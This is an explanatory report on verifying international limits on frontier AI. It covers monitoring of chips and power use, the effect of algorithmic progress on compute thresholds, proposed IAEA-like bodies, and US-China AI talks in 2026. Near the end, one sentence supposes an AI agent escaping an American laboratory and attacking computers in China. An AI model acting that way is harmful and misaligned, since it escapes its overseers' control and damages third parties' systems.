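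The layers that are ready depend on people, and nobody knows how well they would work. A large secret project needs many staff, any of whom might reveal it, but a government could choose loyal staff or threaten their families. A state that learns of a violation through intelligence may refuse to show others how it found out. The technical layers could check compliance more precisely, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around them until researchers make substantial progress.

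The technical layers also involve the old conflict between access and secrecy, since a data centre may hold a company's most valuable model or an army's plans. Harack and colleagues, like Scher and Thiergart, therefore want a shared data centre whose equipment and software all sides have examined. An operator would send it the records of a declared training run, and the centre would repeat parts of the run and report only whether the results matched.

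An inspector would not have to repeat all of a data centre's declared work to check it. If 2 percent of the declared pieces of work were false, a random sample of 150 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one false piece, whatever the size of the data centre. But matching results would show only that the declared work is genuine, and the chips might also have done undeclared work.

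Inspectors can limit that possibility with compute accounting. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 3.65 million chip-days in a year, and the example run needs about 3.47 million. If inspectors could account for 6 percent of the centre's chip-days, they would know that it had not completed the run that year. At a centre with 100,000 chips, they would have to account for about 91 percent. They would also have to add up the unaccounted-for chip-days across years and sites, since a long run could be spread over several of each.

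Another approach is to limit what chips can do. Chips have to exchange large amounts of data to train a model, but much less to run a finished one. Scher and Thiergart suggest arranging chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The groups could run models for customers but could not efficiently train a large model together. This would need physical access and monitoring but only small changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code.

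The timeline for the other tools is less certain. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. They think states could already verify agreements to pool resources, but that rules on AI weapons would remain hard to check even after those five years.

Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. For example, cloud companies' billing records are available now, but a secure counter inside each chip that tracks its operations is not. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms like this would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

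The two forecasts differ partly because they describe different equipment. Inspectors can attach some monitoring devices to existing chips, which avoids waiting for a new generation of chips. Scher and Thiergart think one such design, a secure processor that sits beside the chip and checks its work, could be ready in less than two years. All these dates depend on somebody funding the development, and nobody has yet tested any of the designs against a hostile government in a real data centre.

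### What power use reveals

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested one of these layers, the sensors outside the chips, in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They clamped a sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings, which covered training and inference with 17 language models as well as 25 other tasks. Software then classified the recordings as training, inference or non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on.

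The method works because training has a step that inference lacks. After processing a batch of data, the chip updates the model's internal numbers, and its power use changes in a recognisable way. The sensor belongs to the inspector, so the result does not depend on readings from the operator's software.

An accuracy of 97 percent is too low for a monitor that raises an alarm every time it classifies a five-second period as training. A day contains 17,280 such periods, so if 3 percent of them produced a false alarm, each chip would trigger more than 500 false alarms a day.

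*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that gave fewer false alarms on the same type of chip. The monitor first learns the pattern of the declared work, then raises an alarm only when at least three out of five successive readings differ from it. In the test, it caught all 188 episodes of undeclared training, usually within a few seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

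One false alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but if the observed rate were typical, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. The monitor also needs complete, unfalsified recordings of the declared work. In one trial, the recordings left out idle time, and the monitor flagged an idle chip as suspicious almost continuously.

A single meter for a whole data centre would be easier to manage. During a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found, using simulated data, that a meter could detect at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases. Checking every five minutes would therefore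 produce about three false alarms a day at each site. Other work with a similar rhythm could also set off false alarms.

It is hard to tell how much computing took place from the power a machine drew, because the energy each operation needs varies with the type of calculation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested this method on Nvidia's older A100 chips. In the worst case, a power reading alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of what the machine could do at full speed on its declared type of calculation. When inspectors could also repeat the declared work and had other information about how the chips were running, the figure fell to about 6 percent.

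Six percent may still be too much at a very large site. At full speed, 100,000 H100s can perform about 3.1 × 10²⁷ operations a year, and 6 percent of that is 1.8 × 10²⁶, more than the example run. For 10,000 chips, 6 percent is 1.8 × 10²⁵, well below the example threshold but above the EU's. The 6 percent is an upper limit that assumes every condition favors the cheater, so the amount anyone could hide may be smaller.

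Power meters are better at detecting training than at proving that a run stayed below a threshold. The Lowy Institute calls for tests in working data centres and suggests Australia as a host, since the country has 160 data centres and no leading AI developer to protect.

### Research that lowers the compute needed

A better algorithm could undermine the example rule without anyone breaking it. Parshall uses estimates that better algorithms now cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, and that the factor would be about 1.5 under an agreement that restricts research, like MIRI's. The table applies these rates to the example run over three years.

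| | Operations needed | Time on 10,000 chips | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 347 days | 9.5 years |
| After three years with research limits | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 103 days | 2.8 years |
| After three years without them | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 13 days | 129 days |

Without research limits, a developer could match today's run in about four months at a site too small for satellites to find reliably. It would not have to declare the run, because the run would use far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Research limits would slow the fall in the compute needed, but the threshold would still have to come down every year.

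In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models an agreement to pause frontier AI and finds that as the number and speed of chips grow during the pause, a country that secretly broke the agreement would need less time to reach the level at which the frontier was paused. Other countries would then have less time to respond, so monitoring that was fast enough in the first year might be too slow later.

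*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check compliance with limits on the research itself. Monitoring chips would help less here, because about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight H100s provide, and Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. However, ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large models, so researchers eventually need bigger tests, which are easier to detect.

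People may be easier to watch than small experiments. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers at most are relevant to frontier AI, and lists 28 measures, some of them preventive, in four groups:

- Eight measures deal with secret projects, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews and international search warrants.
- Twelve apply to declared organisations, such as resident auditors, advance registration of research plans and AI software that reviews code for banned work.
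- Five check whether declared chips are running forbidden experiments.
- Three try to stop the spread of algorithms, data and AI systems that can do AI research.

Several of these measures have precedents. An American programme for reporting financial crime gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money that regulators collect, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. But a nuclear inspector checks equipment against a detailed licence, while an auditor in an AI laboratory would have to judge whether an idea was forbidden. Scher leaves open which research an agreement should ban, so it is hard to predict how often auditors would disagree.

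The measures would also intrude on people's lives much more than a power meter does. Some would let inspectors monitor researchers' work computers through software, or use lie detectors, which scientists have not shown to be reliable for screening. Scher acknowledges that some of the 28 measures may be undesirable. Even without them, a legal ban might prevent much frontier research, since most companies and investors avoid illegal projects. Scher guesses that a ban would cut the effort going into this research to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative.

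Scher also expects AI systems to do much, perhaps all, of this research by the time an agreement takes effect. A government that knew every leading human researcher would then know much less about who was making progress, because anyone with a copy of a capable system could use it for research, and smaller systems can run on consumer hardware. But inspectors could read everything an AI system wrote on a monitored chip, with fewer legal and moral objections than if they did the same to a person.

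## Proposed international bodies for AI and the limits of the models

Most proposals for an international AI body borrow the structure of an existing organisation. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals for new bodies and sorts them into seven types, from scientific panels to agencies that enforce restrictions. It warns that proposals modelled on decades-old organisations may not account for how much governments now prefer to adapt existing institutions.

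An early survey of the options, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), divided the possible tasks among four bodies. A commission of experts would try to agree on what the risks are. A governance organisation would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A partnership of governments and companies would widen access to advanced AI. A joint project would carry out safety research.

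Only the governance organisation would do work like that of the IAEA and the Basel Committee. Ho and colleagues thought it would be very hard to monitor compliance adequately across major geopolitical divides. They thought an agreement between smaller rivals was more feasible, but added that the great powers might still share an interest in safety.

### Four designs

| Design | Powers | Members | Route to enforcement |
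|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate like the IAEA or OPCW | Track chips, visit data centres, judge compliance | All states, including the United States and China | Its board, then the UN Security Council |
| Certification of countries | Set minimum standards, certify each country's oversight | Any state, though a small group could start | Certified countries restrict trade with the rest |
| Standards network like the Basel Committee or FSB | Agree on standards, review national rules | Regulators from countries with large AI industries | Peer pressure |
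| Uppsala hybrid | Monitor remotely, inspect automatically after an anomaly | All parties to an AI treaty | Left open |

*Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) describes an inspectorate that would set safety standards, track advanced chips much as the IAEA tracks uranium, and could also run an emergency centre to share information about serious incidents. Wasil connects the idea to a plan by Ian Hogarth, then chair of Britain's AI Safety Institute, under which all research on superintelligence would take place in one secure international laboratory. Inspectors would look for anyone doing such research elsewhere.

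An AI inspectorate would have to apply the same rules to every member, as the OPCW does under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, does not require the five recognised nuclear powers to put all their nuclear activities under safeguards. Since the United States and China have the most capable AI models, an inspectorate that exempted them would miss most of the risk.

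Both countries could also veto Security Council sanctions against themselves. Wasil gives a recent example of how hard it is to act against a permanent member. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine and imposed its own sanctions. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council, but the OPCW had not opened an official investigation by that November, when Wasil was writing. Wasil expects any AI agreement to weaken eventually, but thinks it could give researchers ten or more years to learn how to build advanced systems safely.

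*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies, without involving the Security Council. National regulators would oversee local developers, and the organisation would check whether each country's oversight met minimum standards. Certified countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries specialised chips.

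Suppose an uncertified country exports $10 billion of AI-based goods a year, and meeting the standards would cost it $2 billion. If certified countries buy 10 percent of those exports, a ban costs the country $1 billion and it has no financial reason to join. Joining becomes cheaper only when they buy more than 20 percent, so the first members would have little influence unless they included some large markets.

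Trade sanctions often weaken because each government hopes others will bear the cost. Trager and colleagues would therefore make enforcement a condition of certification after an initial period. A member that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing access to every certified market.

Exclusion should work well against a small exporter. Excluding the United States or China would be much harder, because the other members would have to give up many of the best models and much of the hardware that runs them. Customs officers also cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car part.

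The certification scheme leaves out AI that governments build for their armies and intelligence agencies. Trager and colleagues expect progress on military AI to be slower, and suggest civilian rules could serve as a testing ground. But a government could move a dangerous project into its defence ministry to escape the rules.

A standards network would require even less of its members. Regulators would agree on standards for testing models and protecting them from theft, write the standards into national rules, and review one another's work. The United States, Britain, the European Union and seven other members formed a network of AI safety institutes in November 2024 to develop common testing methods. China was not among them. Maas and Villalobos note that small clubs can often move faster because their members already agree on much.

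Basel standards take effect because national supervisors can give orders to banks, but many countries have no such authority over AI developers. Market pressure may be weaker too. An investor who distrusts a bank's capital ratio can charge it more to borrow, but a customer may prefer a model from a country with lax rules if the model is more capable or refuses fewer requests.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose an organisation that combines features of the two youngest treaty bodies. It would involve industry, as the OPCW does, and rely mainly on remote monitoring, as the CTBTO does. A global network would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, along with any data that companies volunteered. Inspectors would make routine visits to the most important sites and could visit others after an anomaly or at a member's request.

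The main innovation is that an unusual pattern of computing would automatically trigger an inspection. No government would have to accuse another, the step that has kept challenge inspections unused for almost 30 years. Under the test-ban treaty, by contrast, members would have to vote before inspectors could investigate a suspicious tremor.

The number of needless inspections would depend on how sensitive the trigger was. Suppose the network monitors 2,000 data centres, one of which hosts a hidden, banned training run. Each month the trigger has a 90 percent chance of flagging that site and a 1 percent chance of flagging each of the others. Inspectors would receive about 21 alerts a month, of which 20 would be false. Following up every alert would mean about 250 visits a year, which is manageable compared with the IAEA's 3,000, but almost all of them would expose the secrets of a compliant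 site.

Inspectors could wait for a second alert at the same site a month later. If the errors were independent, false alarms would fall to about one every five months, while the chance of catching the banned run would fall only to 81 percent. By then, however, a site with 100,000 chips could have almost finished the 35-day run described earlier. Governments would argue over how sensitive to make detection, and one with something to hide would want it as insensitive as possible. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave that choice for later work and do not say who would punish a violator.

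### Civilian chips in private hands

Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that sarin has no civilian use, while the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Inspectors who find an AI model may therefore have to judge whether its abilities are dangerous, whereas the presence of sarin is itself a violation.

The older bodies have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Nuclear inspectors spend much of their time at civilian plants, and the OPCW visits factories that make ordinary industrial chemicals. A compute threshold would spare inspectors the hardest judgement, because they would only have to establish how large a training run was. But it is a cruder rule, because it covers harmless large models and misses dangerous small ones.

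The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American think tank, rejects the comparison with arms control. It argues that AI is a general-purpose capability, not a class of weapons that governments can count and cap, and that countries compete over the computing power, chip factories, talent and energy it requires. This is less of an obstacle to verification than it seems, since chips and power stations are among the easier things to count. The argument is stronger on motive, because a government that gives up missiles saves money, whereas one that limits computing may give up new medicines, products and tax revenue as well as military power. An AI agreement therefore has to offer more safety than a missile treaty to be worth signing.

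Private companies develop most frontier AI, but this need not prevent an agreement. Banks and chemical plants are also privately owned, and governments apply international rules to them through national law. Daley imagines an AI agreement that would work the same way, with laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters keeping tamper-evident records. Each has its own secrets and incentives, so a government might sign in good faith and then discover that one of its companies had not complied. Bank supervisors face the same risk, but they have had decades to learn what information to request from banks.

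### Rules that go out of date

The inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention date from the 1990s and still largely work, because chemical weapons have changed little. By contrast, Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that the cycle of change in AI is 6 to 24 months.

Even a fairly quick treaty amendment may be too slow for that. After the Novichok attack in England in March 2018, members of the convention agreed in November 2019 to add the agents to its lists, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, as in the earlier example, a compute threshold set on the day of the attack would have been about twelve times too high by then.

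Negotiators could write the agreement so that a threshold falls by two-thirds every year unless members vote to stop the reduction. Alternatively, they could let a technical committee reset the threshold, much as the Basel Committee revises its standards without a treaty amendment.

A flexible treaty solves the legal problem but makes inspectors' work harder every year. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes 32,000 H100s about 90 days. If the threshold were cut to a third, a run at the new limit would take 10,700 chips for the same time, and after a second such cut about 3,600. Satellites can reliably find only sites with more than about 10,000 of these chips, so if the threshold kept pace with research, they could no longer reliably find sites running at the limit after little more than a year. Newer, faster chips would shorten that time.

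Daley adds that training is no longer the only way to make a model more capable. Some models give better answers when they compute for longer during use, which requires no new training run. He still defends monitoring training compute for now, partly because inspectors can detect a large run before anyone uses the finished model, but he does not expect training compute to remain a good proxy for capability.

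### Copies that nobody can recall

Inspectors can seal a container of plutonium or watch a state destroy a missile, but once a developer publishes an AI model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can copy them. If 1,000 people downloaded a dangerous model and each had a 99 percent chance of obeying an order to delete it, the chance that all of them would do so would be about 0.004 percent.

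The best of these open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. If the gap is six months, strict controls on a closed model delay the spread of its abilities by about that long. Companies and governments can use the time to fix vulnerable software or prepare other defences.

An agreement could apply its rules before publication, since a developer needs a large training run whether or not it plans to release the weights. The same inspectors could monitor open-weight and closed developers, and members could require safety tests before release. This approach works only if every country with capable open-weight developers joins, including China, which has the strongest. It also would not cover models that are already public, though anyone who wants to run thousands of copies at once still needs many chips.

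### A lead that might last

Cheating on a missile treaty might give a country a few years' advantage, but some people expect the first country to build far more capable AI to gain a permanent advantage. No realistic penalty could outweigh that, so by the deterrence formula given earlier, an AI agreement would need almost perfect detection of cheating.

Whether a state prefers racing to an agreement depends on how likely it thinks it is to win and on what it expects to gain or lose. If winning is worth 100 to a state, losing is worth −200, and an agreement that holds is worth 0 to both sides, the state will prefer to race only if it thinks its chance of winning is better than two in three. Two rivals may both believe their chances are that good, although at most one of them can be right.

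If the race also has a 20 percent chance of ending in a disaster that costs each side 500, even a state that was otherwise sure to win would expect 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500, or −20, and would prefer the agreement. A leader who thinks the chance of disaster is 2 percent has little reason to give up a likely victory. The disagreement about AI treaties is therefore largely about how dangerous the technology is.

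The small gap between open and closed models suggests that leads in AI have been short so far, which should make governments doubt that they can keep one. But this is weak evidence about a future in which AI systems do most of the research, because a small lead might then grow.

Daley accepts that verification cannot create a shared interest where none exists. American-Soviet treaties rested partly on the knowledge that neither side could stop the other from destroying it. A country that expects to win an AI race permanently has no similar reason for restraint.

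### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley starts from a deliberately demanding case in which the United States and China agree to declare any training run above a set size in advance and to let a jointly governed secretariat monitor it. Neither country has to stop its runs. The agreement provides warning, which requires less of a state than a cap on what it may build. Both countries might want it if they would otherwise spend heavily on emergency responses to surprises.

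His central claim is that progress on one part of verification can make another part worse. He builds on Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security, and on Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), which argues that better monitoring technology does not always make a treaty easier to reach.

With AI, the secretariat might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. A rival with the same records could work out how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable a country's computing is and which sites do military work. It could also keep the records and analyse them again years later with better software, so the host has to consider what future systems might extract from them.

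A numerical example shows how an improvement can backfire. Let *x* be the share of its records that a host hands over. Suppose that inspectors have a 0.6*x* chance of detecting a violation, and that this chance must be at least 30 percent to deter cheating. They then need at least half the records. Suppose also that the chance of exposing an important secret is 0.4*x*, and that the host will accept a risk of at most 24 percent. The host will then hand over at most 60 percent of the records, so any share between 50 and 60 percent suits both sides.

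Then better software raises the chance of detection to 0.9*x* and the chance of exposure to 0.8*x*. Inspectors now need only a third of the records, but the host will hand over only 30 percent, so the agreement fails even though detection has improved. If the software had raised the chance of exposure only to 0.6*x*, the host would have accepted 40 percent and the agreement would have survived with less data than before. The result therefore depends on how much each gain in detection adds to the risk of exposure. The host may also refuse because it fears that the chance of exposure is 0.8*x* when it is actually 0.6*x*.

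In Daley's account, politics creates a cycle. A host that fears spying hands over less data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, as opponents of a nuclear test ban did over the possibility of muffled explosions. Stricter checks require more access, which increases the host's fear of spying.

Daley proposes ways to slow the cycle. Monitoring systems should separate information about compliance from all other information, and let the host confirm what inspectors collected and kept. Daley calls this filterability, and says nobody yet knows whether it would work against a hostile state. He also proposes that experts whom both sides trust test possible ways of cheating before a political fight begins, and publish their conclusions but not the methods. Joint technical work has helped before. An international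 group of scientists spent two decades testing ideas that later became part of the nuclear test-ban monitoring network, though AI negotiators would need results much sooner.

The cycle is a risk but not inevitable. Satellites improved monitoring in the 1960s and made the 1972 limits on launchers possible, mainly because neither side had to hand anything over. The shared data centre that Harack and colleagues, among others, propose would also break the cycle, if it worked, because inspectors would learn only whether a declared run matched the records. Daley's argument applies best to methods that collect a lot of detailed data and rely on software to interpret it, such as the Uppsala hybrid, with its streams of power and cloud data.

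### Where governments and companies stand

The United States has opposed a global authority for AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his government rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. In November 2026 President Trump said that he opposed and would not allow strong regulation meant to control or suppress AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

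China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. At a briefing covered by the Russian news agency Sputnik (2026), a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether a new dialogue with Washington meant that Beijing was adopting the narrower American approach, which focuses on safety and on warnings between a few parties. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, repeated China's support for the UN and said Beijing was also willing to keep talking to the United States.

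The UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists in August 2025 to assess the evidence on AI. It resembles the expert commission in Ho and colleagues' survey and cannot set rules or inspect anyone. Such panels can take a long time to gain authority. Almost two decades of international scientific assessments came before the UN's climate panel, a point Maas and Villalobos cite. Britain will chair the Group of Twenty in 2027 and could use the role to press for the safe release of advanced models, as Andrew Bailey has urged the group to do.

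Leaders of AI companies have supported international bodies in principle. In 2023, OpenAI's founders called for something like the IAEA to oversee superintelligence, and Wasil reports that Demis Hassabis favoured a joint international laboratory similar to the CERN physics centre. Staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft helped write the 2023 proposals from Ho, Trager and their colleagues. The companies' latest commitments, such as hiring auditors under the White House accord, are voluntary and purely American.

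### Talk, warning and verification between Washington and Beijing

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in New York in September 2026, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (2026). Days later, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments made the dialogue official and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The White House promised another exchange "by November", and the Chinese government promised one in November.

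On 10 November Bessent said the US and China would use the dialogue to share methods of testing models and create a direct channel for warning of serious incidents, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. A week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

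Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not defined them. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He referred first to any military decision and then to major operations. A rule limited to major operations would exclude many military decisions.

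Bessent did not mention a separate session of the dialogue or a working alert channel in those remarks, and neither government appears to have announced one by early December. The November exchange may have produced nothing beyond the leaders' conversation.

| Type of cooperation | What it involves | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Talk | Exchanging views on risks | Officials met in September; leaders discussed AI in November |
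| Warning | Telling the other side about an incident or a planned training run | Both sides agreed to a channel for incidents, with no public sign that it is working |
| Verification | Testing whether the other side's statements are true | No agreement |

A warning can be useful without verification. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and began to attack computers in China, the United States would have good reason to say so quickly, before China mistook the attack for a deliberate one. It would have less reason to report an accident in a secret military project, and if China received no warning, it could not tell whether anything had happened.

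The promise on military decisions is also hard to verify, because an observer can see a missile launch but not whether an officer weighed the computer's advice or simply approved it.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, a month before Khrushchev withdrew his offer of test-ban inspections. So rivals can accept a channel for warnings while refusing inspectors. Unlike the nuclear hotline, a channel for AI requires them to decide in advance which incidents to report.

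The American government still treats its lead in AI as protection. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent called the lead of American laboratories the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The government therefore has little reason to give China early notice of its own training runs, as in the bargain Daley describes. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the Group of Twenty summit in Miami.
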